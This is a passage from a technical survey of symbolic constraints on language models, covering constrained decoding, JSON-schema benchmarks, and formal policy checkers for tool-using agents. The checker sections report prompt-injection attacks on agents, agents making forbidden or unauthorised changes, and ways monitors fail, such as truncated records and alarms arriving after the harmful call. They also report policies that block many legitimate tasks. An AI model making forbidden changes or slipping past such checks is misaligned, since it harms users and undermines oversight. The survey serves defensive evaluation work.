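0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1) ≈ 0.083

or about 8%. Masking chooses A about eleven times as often as it should, and then forces the text into continuations that the model would rarely have written.

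*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how masking can distort a model's probabilities. A model writes five binary digits, with every string equally likely, and the rule allows only 00000 and strings that start with 1. That makes 17 permitted strings, so each should have probability 1/17. But when masking blocks disallowed digits at each step, the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only zeros can follow a 0, so the model writes 00000 half the time.

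When Zhang and colleagues asked for a sentence ending in "in the park", a masking tool called Guidance produced a string of unrelated words that ended "an heavily secured.in the park". The output followed the rule but was useless, because masking did nothing to prepare for the ending until the last few tokens.

### Estimating whether a text will comply

The simplest exact remedy is to let the model write freely and discard every text that breaks the rule. In the example with two openings, 10.9% of texts pass, so the program needs about nine attempts for each usable text. The method becomes impractical if only one text in a million passes.

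Another remedy keeps the mask and corrects for it by reweighting. Whenever the mask removes tokens, the program records the share of probability left, and the product of these shares is the text's weight. Suppose that after opening A, the mask removes 99% of the probability at one later step. Texts that start with A then have weight 0.01, and texts that start with B have weight 1. Among 1,000 masked drafts, about 900 start with A and have a total weight of 9, while 100 start with B and have a total weight of 100. If the program draws its final text from these drafts in proportion to their weights, A has a probability of 9/109, the correct 8%. However, most of the drafts are wasted. Sequential Monte Carlo methods reduce the waste by reweighting unfinished drafts, so the program can drop those with low weights early.

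A program could avoid bad openings altogether if it could calculate the chance that each token leads to a permitted text. It would multiply the model's probability for each token by that chance to get the correct result at every step. But an exact calculation requires summing over all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length.

Zhang and colleagues' system, Ctrl-G, uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler text generator, to estimate the chance that the finished text will comply. The hidden Markov model moves between hidden states, each with fixed probabilities for the token it produces and for the next state. What comes later depends only on the current state, so a program can work backwards from the end of the text, computing the chance of compliance for each pair of a hidden state and an automaton state from the chances one step later. For their largest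 test, Zhang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states on 5 million samples from the language model.

The estimate doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If it put opening A's chance at 2% instead of 1%, A's probability would be 15% instead of 8%, which is still much better than 90%. Such errors don't affect compliance, because the estimate is zero whenever the rule can no longer be satisfied.

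*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that Ctrl-G works only for rules that an automaton can express, and doesn't guarantee the correct probabilities. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) describes a successor that combines automata and hidden Markov models with sequential Monte Carlo, and needs far fewer drafts than methods that start from ordinary masking.

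Özgü and colleagues extended the idea to grammars. They let a model write 1,000 texts freely, recorded the parser's state at each token, and noted whether the finished text was valid. They then trained a small statistical model to predict validity from the parser's state and the next token. They measured the remaining distortion with the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities are exactly right. Over 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, it averaged 0.16 with masking and 0.04 with their correction, which took no longer to run than masking. An earlier sampling method, ASAp, averaged 0.35 and took more than five times as long, though they had to stop it at 100 samples per grammar, before it could converge. On four database queries, the correction helped with three and made one worse.

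*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and rewards complete outputs, so that the model can learn to avoid openings that lead to bad outputs.

### Required phrases and lengths

Zhang and colleagues compared Ctrl-G with other systems on story writing. The systems had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, and in most of the tests they also had to include certain phrases, keep the word count within a set range, or both. Ctrl-G steered TULU2, a model with 7 billion parameters, while the other systems received the rules as instructions. Three people rated each text from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules. The table shows averages over 100 stories for each combination of task and rules.

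| System | Compliance, continuing | Quality, continuing | Compliance, filling gaps | Quality, filling gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2 | 23% | 3.83 | 12% | 2.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 4.38 | 29% | 2.27 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 4.40 | 36% | 3.44 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 4.08 | 100% | 3.67 |

The best measure of how much the rules reduce quality is the difference between Ctrl-G's ratings with and without them. Requiring both phrases and a length lowered its rating from 4.13 to 3.96 for continuations and from 3.77 to 3.59 for text that filled gaps. These losses of less than 0.2 points are small given that the texts complied fully with the rules. However, each text was the most probable of 128 candidates, so ratings might fall further with fewer candidates.

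The comparison with GPT-4 is out of date. Current models follow instructions better, so the gap in compliance is probably smaller now, although they are still not guaranteed to comply.

### Compliance with real software formats

A JSON schema is a rule that lists the fields an output must contain and the values each field may have. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested tools that enforce them. Each tool had one attempt per schema, with 40 seconds to prepare and 40 seconds to write. The table shows how often the result was a valid output:

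| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | Outlines | XGrammar | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 89% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 59% | 79% | 29% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 29% | 52% | 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 3% | 28% | 9% |

(OpenAI's service used a different language model from the others, so its figures aren't directly comparable.)

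On difficult schemas, these tools fell far short of the 100% compliance that a hard constraint gives in theory. Outlines often ran out of time. XGrammar accepted most schemas but enforced some of them only partly. In the official test suite for JSON schemas, it let forbidden outputs through in 38 of 45 categories, compared with one for Guidance. OpenAI's service rejected 91% of the difficult schemas, but all its outputs for the rest were valid. For safety-critical uses, rejecting a schema is better than enforcing it only partly, because the developer finds out that there is no guarantee. The tools have probably improved since this test in January 2025.

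Enforcing a rule can make text generation faster. The Guidance library took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the unconstrained model, because it fills in some tokens without running the model when the schema allows only one option.

Programming languages have stricter rules than JSON. A type system can forbid passing text to a function that takes a number, and a type-constrained decoder masks tokens that would cause this error. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that whether constraints on code help depends on how well the enforced language matches the target language. With a good match, a model with 2 billion parameters gained more than one with 32 billion. With a bad match, the mask can block correct programs, as a grammar for an old version of a language would block newer syntax. A program can also pass every type check and still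 be wrong, for example by returning the smaller of two numbers when it should return the larger.

### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Developers often want a model to solve a problem and return the answer in JSON. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that asking for JSON can make the answer worse. On school maths problems, GPT-3.5 was right 76% of the time in plain text and 75% when the prompt asked for JSON. Accuracy fell to 49% when the prompt also prescribed the fields, even though almost all the outputs were readable. On classification tasks, however, a strict JSON setting often did as well as plain text or better.

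Part of the damage came from the order of the output. When GPT-3.5 had to join the last letters of several words, its strict JSON setting always put the answer before the reasoning. A model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it.

*Say What You Mean*, Kurt's reply for .txt, a company that develops structured-output software, objected that the prompts weren't comparable. One of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompt and ran the last-letter task on Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the original study. Accuracy was 73% without the mask and 77% with it. The difference of six questions out of 150 is too small to show that masking helps, but the result is good evidence against a large drop in accuracy.

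Geng and colleagues reused Kurt's prompts with a slightly newer Llama model. On all three reasoning tasks, the four tools they tested did at least as well as the unconstrained model, with gains of at most 3.7 points. Guidance did best, but the benchmark comes from the Guidance project's repository, so an independent test was needed.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, provided one that separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open models problems in maths, science and logic:

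| Condition | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Prompt asks for a format | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Prompt asks for a format, and a mask enforces it | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Tam and colleagues were right that a required format can lower accuracy, but the mask causes only a small part of the drop. Better sampling methods correct only for the mask, so they can recover at most that part.

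With JSON enforced, newer commercial models lost little or nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.6 points on average and Grok 4.1 Fast gained 4.3. GPT-5.4-nano also did well with JSON, but its maths accuracy fell by 59 points when a mask enforced XML, another data format. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a number. According to Lee and colleagues, this is probably because its training on structured output concentrated on JSON.

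Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses for some recent models. Fan tested only prompts and the providers' own output modes, without grammar masks. On hard maths problems, a long and detailed JSON schema lowered Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%, but Sonnet 4.6's only from 89.3% to 88.7%. About half of Haiku's answers had hit the length limit. With a limit four times as high, its accuracy recovered to 84.0%.

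The two results for Haiku 4.5 are compatible because Lee and colleagues used simple schemas. In Fan's tests, a schema with one reasoning field and one answer field didn't hurt Haiku's performance either. Sonnet's result is less certain than it looks, because the model scored only 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test with the long schema. Fan attributes these scores to a change in the provider's service but didn't confirm this.

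Fan also tested Opus 4.7, a stronger model, on 133 competition maths problems. It scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, and these results don't show whether using JSON would lower their scores on harder problems.

Developers can avoid most of the loss by letting the model reason before the format applies. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second step, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. This method requires running the model twice. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) needs only one run because it switches the mask on only when the model writes a trigger token. By contrast, when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, which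 left it no room to reason, its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%.

### Valid but wrong

Compliance with a format can hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, on simple arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. If only correct answers in valid JSON are counted, the loss was just one percentage point, because many of the correct answers without enforcement were in an unusable format. More seriously, the share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. Software can detect a malformed output and try again, but a format check does not catch a wrong answer in a valid format.

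A second test avoided this complication. Ray asked one of the models to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid whether or not a mask enforced the schema, but 91.5% were correct without the mask and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, the entry for a 30-minute meeting with Leo had the correct date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

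A stricter schema could help with this error. If the developer limited meetings to 60 minutes, the schema would block 180 but still allow 45. It would also block a genuine request for a three-hour meeting. To rule out every wrong duration, the rule would have to refer to what the user asked for, and a program would have to extract that from the request correctly. The scope objection applies here too, because the schema constrains the type of the value without checking whether the value is correct.

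Harmful content is even harder to exclude. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) notes that properties such as style and safety have no simple logical definition and depend on the meaning of the whole text. A developer can easily turn a list of banned words into an automaton, but the list would block a news report about a murder and allow a politely worded threat. Similarly, a schema can require an email to have a recipient, a subject and a body, but a fraudulent email can meet those requirements too.

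## Benchmark tests of formal policies for tool-using language-model agents

Many language models now work as agents that call tools, which are software functions that send an email, move money or change a patient's record. A JSON schema can ensure only that a call has the right format. A policy checker is meant to determine whether the agent should make the call at that moment.

### How a checker decides on a tool call

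A language model calls a tool by writing out the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software reads this text, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. A policy checker compares each call with the rules before the tool runs. If the rules forbid the call, the software doesn't run the tool, and the agent receives a message with the reason and can try something else.

Suppose a shop's policy says that an agent may refund an order only after the customer who placed it has passed an identity check. As a formal rule, this becomes "at every step, if the call is a refund to customer c, then c passed an identity check at some earlier step". In the following invented conversation, order 17 belongs to Ana and order 23 belongs to Ben:

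| Step | Proposed call | Checker's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 17 | Allow | The rule covers only refunds |
| 2 | Refund $40 on order 17 | Block | Ana has not passed a check |
| 3 | Check Ana's identity | Allow | The check succeeds, and the checker records it |
| 4 | Refund $40 on order 17 | Allow | Ana passed a check at step 3 |
| 5 | Refund $60 on order 23 | Block | Ben has not passed a check |

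To enforce a rule on single calls, such as "no refund above $100", a checker needs only the proposed call. The identity rule depends on earlier calls, so the checker also needs a record of those calls and their results. It also has to connect each refund to the right person, because a rule that required only that someone had passed a check would allow the refund on Ben's order.

The rule says nothing about whether Ana is owed a refund. If she kept the goods, the checker still allows step 4.

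### What a recorded run has to contain

The easiest way to test a policy is to apply it to recorded runs. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with two collections. AgentDojo contains runs of agents doing banking, travel and office tasks, many of them with hostile text in the data the agent reads. STAC contains 483 chains of calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. Replaying recorded runs tests every policy on the same behaviour, but it can't show how an agent would react to a blocked call, as the section on proofs explained.

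Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules in temporal logic. Each requires approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains and 70.1% of the successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent in AgentDojo. They also flagged 29.3% of that agent's 123 legitimate runs.

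That false alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking. If 10 of every 1,000 runs were harmful, the general rules would flag about 7 of them along with 290 legitimate runs, so about one alarm in 42 would be real. Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for selecting runs for human review.

The five rules refer to earlier events in a run, but on this data they worked like rules that check each call separately. None of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval, so the rules flagged every call of a risky type, and a list of keywords would have produced the same results. In the banking tasks, where legitimate users also want payments made, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of legitimate runs.

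The approvals are missing because each AgentDojo run contains exactly one message from the user, so the user cannot approve anything the agent proposes later. In STAC, an approval came before the harmful step in only 3 of 483 chains. By contrast, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that requires the agent to ask for confirmation. None of the three attack and risk collections they examined recorded real times, so rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" could not be tested on them.

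A more specific rule worked better where the record contained useful history. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced "every transfer needs an approval" with a rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient doesn't appear in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 of 25 legitimate runs to 6, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The remaining false alarms are hard to avoid with this kind of rule, because a first payment to a new supplier also goes to an unknown account. The rule can also fail if outsiders can write into the history, so they restricted it to the results of lookups that the agent itself had made, without lowering detection or adding false alarms.

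A checker with reliable logic can still give wrong results if its facts are unreliable. Four logic checkers, one of them formally verified, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. In the AgentDojo runs, the program that prepared the facts at first treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, which also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. It also misread some calls that only look up information. Correcting both mistakes raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

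Timing also limits what a checker could prevent. An alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, at that call in another 17.7%, and never in the remaining 29.9%.

### Gates that lacked the evidence they needed

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested checks on running agents. The tests used tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and can change a database. Im ran 2,160 conversations with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. In some of them, a "gate" examined each change the agent proposed. If the gate rejected a change, it asked the agent to correct it, and in the strictest setting it ended the conversation if the correction failed.

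Without gates, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. The gates did not significantly reduce such changes. The most encouraging result came from GPT-4.1-mini on airline tasks, where 11 matched conversations had a forbidden change only without the gates and 4 only with them, which could be due to chance. With GPT-4.1 on retail tasks, the gates turned 17 correct outcomes into failures and 4 failures into correct outcomes. That difference was also not significant after Im corrected for the number of comparisons.

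The gates were themselves a language model judging each change, so the study is not a direct test of symbolic constraints. But the mistakes Im traced would also affect a formal rule. To save space, the gate received only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one conversation, an order's status began at character 950, and the gate rejected a valid change on the grounds that the status was unconfirmed. In another, it rejected a cancellation and a return because it found no identity check, although the customer had passed one early in the conversation. A formal version of the refund rule would make the same mistake if its record left out step 3. Im did not measure how much of the overall result this defect explains.

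The study also shows that a policy's apparent success can depend on how it is scored. Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden changes in a sample of 120 conversations, and a language-model judge passed all 11. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one had happened, but it missed 25 other conversations in which the agent made a needed change wrongly or at the wrong time. A stronger judge with access to the written policy caught all 11 forbidden changes but also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct conversations.

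### FORGE: formal rules with the agent running

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete test of formal policies. Its system, FORGE, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which of them could have influenced which. FORGE's rules use Datalog, a database language that can follow these chains of influence. For example, a rule can block an external email if both untrusted content and confidential data could have influenced it, directly or through any number of steps.

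Palumbo and colleagues prove that no forbidden action goes ahead if every relevant action passes through the checker and the facts in the graph are accurate. Im's gates failed even with accurate facts.

Tests on AgentDojo compared two FORGE policies with a simpler defence, a tool filter. With the filter, a language model picks the tools needed for the user's request and the software disables the rest. The information-flow policy blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted content. The provenance policy checks whether the user requested the action and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. In all four versions below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

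| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Both formal policies stopped nearly all attacks, but the provenance policy also prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the legitimate tasks it would otherwise have finished, and the information-flow policy prevented about 60%. These losses are the best available estimate of the harm done by wrongly blocked actions, because the benchmark counts finished tasks and not individual mistaken refusals. Average time per run rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 with the provenance policy and to 10.2 with the information-flow policy.

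Comparison with the tool filter makes the case for formal rules less clear. The provenance policy prevented about two more attacks per hundred attempts than the filter did, but agents using it completed about eleven fewer tasks per hundred. That loss is worth accepting if a successful attack could empty a bank account, but not if it could only misfile a calendar entry. The filter has no formal guarantee, since it depends on a language model choosing the right tools.

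Results were better in customer service. FORGE raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% on the same 50 airline tasks that Im used, and from 86.3% to 87.4% on 114 retail tasks. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 improved by 7.5 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 14.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by 1.5. All three models now have newer versions, which may break the policy less often and so gain less from FORGE.

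A checker can raise task success because breaking the airline's policy usually means failing the task. If an agent tries to cancel a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to cancel, the checker blocks the irreversible mistake and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can still finish the conversation correctly. The gains came from the 33 of 150 combinations of an airline task and a model in which FORGE blocked at least one action. Success in those rose by 31.1 percentage points. FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond, and conversations took at most about 7% longer.

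Im's results differed from those of Palumbo and colleagues on the same airline tasks, but this doesn't show that formal logic made the difference, because the agents and the facts available to the checkers also differed. Palumbo and colleagues also tested their rules on the same two policies they had written them for. A fair comparison would test a formal checker and a language-model gate with the same agent and the same complete record.

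A smaller experiment tested the FORGE checker in a system that searches for links between drugs and health problems. Agents had to register before using a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised requests over 15 trials. FORGE blocked every unauthorised request, and the agents registered after each refusal and tried again. All 15 answers were correct either way, and the average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with FORGE.

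### VIGIL: rules about whole runs

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on violations that no single call reveals. In one example, an agent used a set of tools to process dashcam video. The written instructions required some intermediate results to be validated before another tool used them. The agent estimated the camera's own motion, then used the estimate to mark moving objects without validating it. Every call looked normal, and the final file passed its format check.

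VIGIL converts each call into an event with an action, named arguments, an output and a status. A language model translates the written instructions into rules about these events, and a logic solver checks whether the run satisfies them. If it doesn't, the solver identifies the call responsible. Li and colleagues tested VIGIL and three alternatives on 152 recorded runs:

| Checker | Violating runs caught (of 72) | Legitimate runs flagged (of 80) |
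|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec, which decides when the agent proposes an action | 34 | 12 |
| Progent, which permits only listed types of call | 40 | 47 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |

Rules about the whole run clearly helped on these tasks. The advantage almost disappeared on AgentDojo, where a single call is usually enough to identify the violation. VIGIL's F1 score there was 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for the language-model judge. Removing the arguments of calls from the events lowered VIGIL's detection rate on the 152 runs from 95.8% to 63.9%, which is more evidence that the record a policy uses limits how well it can work.

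Checking a run took 4.4 seconds on average, with 4.1 seconds spent on translation and 0.3 on the solver. A developer could store and reuse the translated rules. The test used recorded runs, so it did not measure task completion.

### VEPA: rules that change with feedback

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that nobody can write a complete policy in advance. It describes each action with eight fields, including who acts, what data is involved, who receives it and whether the action is authorised. A typical rule blocks an action if the data is confidential and the recipient is outside the organisation.

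After each batch of actions, some of the decisions are labelled right or wrong, either by people or from benchmark data. A language model then proposes changes to the rules. A program rejects any change that would make two rules give opposite answers for the same action, then searches the remaining versions for one that fixes new errors without undoing earlier successes. A rule takes effect only after enough labelled cases support it.

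By the end of the tests, the active rules covered about 80% to 89% of new actions, depending on the benchmark. On the actions they covered, their average F1 score was 0.81 on one safety benchmark and 0.76 on another, 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the best alternative. Without the program that rejects invalid changes, the score on a mixed set of tasks fell by 0.13. Checking one rule took about 0.25 milliseconds, but a language model may first have to fill in the eight fields. The guarantees don't cover mistakes it makes when filling them in.

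An F1 score of 0.81 doesn't show whether the rules more often allowed harmful actions or refused legitimate ones. The benchmarks also consist of labelled actions rather than live tasks, so they don't measure how much work an agent would complete under these rules.

### From a written policy to formal rules

Most organisations already have written policies, often hundreds of lines long, and turning them into formal rules by hand is slow. For MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents work with electronic medical records, Hong and colleagues had prepared a safety policy of 88 rules and hand-coded 23 of them. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried to automate the work. All three work for Sondera, a company that publishes software for enforcing such policies. Their method has four steps:

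1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and lists the actions and data fields that rules may mention.
2. A language model, the generator, drafts rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon.
3. A program, the hard critic, checks the draft for syntax errors, unknown names, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect. It returns any errors to the generator, which gets up to three more attempts.
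4. Another language model, the soft critic, compares the rules with the written policy and sends back criticism.

The hard critic is reliable but can find only defects in form. The soft critic checks whether a well-formed rule has the intended meaning, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the generator.

One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a translation error. The written instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation left out the word "bulk". The resulting rule was valid and consistent, but it flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. Palumbo and colleagues, who used translation for their customer-service rules, warn that a translator may also omit a clause or add a rule with no basis in the text. They therefore recommend checking, before the rules are used, that each written requirement has a rule and that each rule is based on a written requirement.

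Mondl and colleagues report that their rules covered substantially more of the policy than the 23 hand-written ones. In their tests, 15 rules drawn from the policy text blocked at least one call. Another 14 rules also blocked at least one call, but the written policy alone would not have produced them. In a separate step, a language model copied them from restrictions in the code of Hong and colleagues' tools.

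The tests measured success by how many recorded runs the rules blocked. On ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, and on tasks designed to provoke violations, they blocked all 99. The number of blocked runs is a poor measure because a checker that refused every change would have scored slightly higher. The results provide almost no evidence that the rules could distinguish a dangerous change from a routine one.

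Two of the rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with and to obtain confirmation before making a change. Blocking these calls may have been correct, since an agent that doesn't ask for confirmation breaks the policy. But if the benchmark, like AgentDojo, provides nobody to give confirmation, no agent can comply. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could complete under their rules, though they warn that overly strict policies make agents less useful, which leads developers to switch the protection off.

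Some requirements are hard to express as formal rules, however good the translator is. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five general rules to R-Judge, a collection of 571 labelled agent records, and flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, where the harm depends on what a text means rather than which tool the agent called.

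Other requirements depend on facts that a program has to extract from a conversation. In FORGE's airline rules, whether a customer may cancel can depend on the reason they give. The logic for combining that reason with the fare rules is exact, but a program first has to identify the reason from the customer's words. Similarly, the MedAgentBench policy allows access to records only for patient care. A rule can check the purpose an agent states, but not whether the statement is true.

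A written policy can also be ambiguous. In Im's study, the two human reviewers, Im and a colleague from the same organisation, independently judged whether agents had complied with the airline and retail policies. They agreed on 65% of the conversations, and on 74% after they met and settled on a narrower definition. The second figure corresponds to a kappa of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A formal rule can express only one reading of a policy, so the person who approves the rule is making policy as well as translating it.

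### Editing a policy and noticing what it omits

The evidence for control is better here than for most other uses of symbolic constraints. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues replaced the information-flow policy with the provenance policy and left the agent and the checker unchanged. The number of completed tasks nearly doubled, and the share of successful attacks stayed below 1%. Editing the policy changed the agent's behaviour as intended, without retraining.

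Software such as the hard critic can also find contradictions in an edited policy, but it can't find a missing rule by examining the others, because a policy with a gap can still be consistent. Palumbo and colleagues write that if a policy omits a required condition, enforcement "cannot recover the missing intent".

Li and colleagues found such a gap in a published set of instructions for testing software. Under the instructions, agents had to switch off the memory limits of two test programs when using a tool for finding memory errors. But the instructions gave a different setting for each program and did not include the general rule behind both. An agent used the tool and left both limits on, which can make the tests miss crashes. VIGIL detected this with a general rule based on a warning in the tool's documentation. Without such a rule, the instructions would not cover a test program added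 later.

Learning from feedback, as VEPA does, can fill some gaps, but only after someone has labelled the failures, and it is slow for rare events. Suppose all error rates are equally likely at the start, and a rule may take effect only when there is a 95% probability that its error rate is below 10%. The rule then needs 28 supporting cases and no contradictory ones. Those cases may accumulate within days for everyday mistakes, such as sending files to the wrong address, but an expert has to write the rule in advance for a failure that happens once a year.

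A record with no violations should therefore name the policy it was checked against. In *ADMITBench*, a framework for checking the advice of language models in industrial plants, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) define a pass as one proposed action satisfying one version of one plant's encoded rules. They add that a pass doesn't establish that the model, the rules or the plant is safe.

Because of the same limit, a team that reviews only the blocked calls in a checker's log will keep loosening its policy without finding the missing rules. Blocked calls reveal rules that are too strict, because a customer or an agent complains. The effects of a missing rule appear among the calls the checker allowed, such as a refund to Ana for goods she never returned.

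## Proofs and tests of whether learned concepts mean what their names say

A policy checker's rules refer to tool calls, and ordinary software identifies which calls are refunds. When a rule refers to something in an image, such as a pedestrian, a neural network detects it. The network often learns to do this without any training images labelled "pedestrian". The claim that rules make a system interpretable depends on whether the concepts the network learns match what people mean by the words in the rules.

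### Tracing a decision back to its concepts

If a decision follows from named concepts by explicit rules, as in the traffic light example, anyone can trace it back to those concepts, and a user can correct a concept that is wrong. Marra and colleagues add that developers can fine-tune the network on these corrections so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

The trace doesn't cover the step from image to concepts, though. Concept labels are expensive, so developers usually label only the final decision. Any set of concepts that leads to the right decisions then gets a perfect training score.

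Marra and colleagues give an extreme example in which a network reads three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits add up to the third. The network can always satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0. The trace then shows correct arithmetic on digits that aren't in the images.

A network can also satisfy an "if ... then" rule by never predicting that the "if" part is true. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* describes a digit classifier that gets no labelled images of a 6. Instead it gets the rule "if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6". The network can satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, and then it never learns what a 6 looks like.

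### A car that stops for the wrong reason

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a more dangerous case. A car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose its network learns to output "red light" whenever it sees either one, and never outputs "pedestrian". Engineers later reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

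| On the street | Network's output | Car's decision | Ambulance's decision | Correct decision for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

The car makes the right decision on every street, so no test of its decisions can reveal the fault. An ambulance with the same fault could kill someone. Even in the car, the fault makes the explanations wrong, so a passenger who asks why it stopped for a pedestrian gets the answer "red light".

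The ambulance example is a thought experiment, but it shows a problem with the claim about control as well as the claim about interpretability. The new rule is sensible and the system follows it exactly, yet the change makes the system dangerous.

Formal verification may not help either. An engineer might try to prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on. This network never turns "pedestrian" on, so the proof succeeds trivially.

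Shortcuts also affect reinforcement learning agents. In an example from the 2026 survey by Marconato and colleagues, an agent has to reach a gem and a pickaxe, in either order, before it goes to a door. It can swap the two names without losing any reward, and the swap matters only if a later task requires only one of the objects. Marconato and colleagues also point out that a shortcut does no harm if all that matters is accurate decisions that comply with the current rules.

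### Four images and sixty answers

The survey gives an arithmetic example in which the shortcuts can be counted. The training set contains images of a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network must assign a digit from 0 to 9 to each image separately, although the training labels give only the sums.

Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit both examples. Only one is intended. Another maps the 4 to 3, the 5 to 6, the 3 to 1 and the 2 to 4. It gets both sums right (3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5) but every digit wrong.

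Thousands more images with the same two sums would not rule out any of the 60, but new sums would:

| Training sums | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| "4" + "5" = 9 and "3" + "2" = 5 | 60 |
| The same, and "4" + "2" = 6 | 6 |
| The same, and "4" + "4" = 8 | 1 |

The third sum links the two pairs. The network can assign the 2 any value from 0 to 5, and that value determines the other three. The fourth sum leaves only one possible value for the 4, and that determines the rest.

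Testing on fresh images of the original two sums can't identify the correct assignment either, because all 60 assignments score 100%. The wrong assignment above fails only on a new combination, such as "5" + "3", where it gives 6 + 1 = 7 instead of 8.

### Why answer labels cannot settle the matter

Whenever the rules give the same answer for two different sets of concepts, answer labels alone cannot determine the concepts, even with unlimited data. The proof starts with a network that correctly identifies the concepts in every image. If the network is changed to output the second set for images that show the first, every answer stays the same, so the training score does too.

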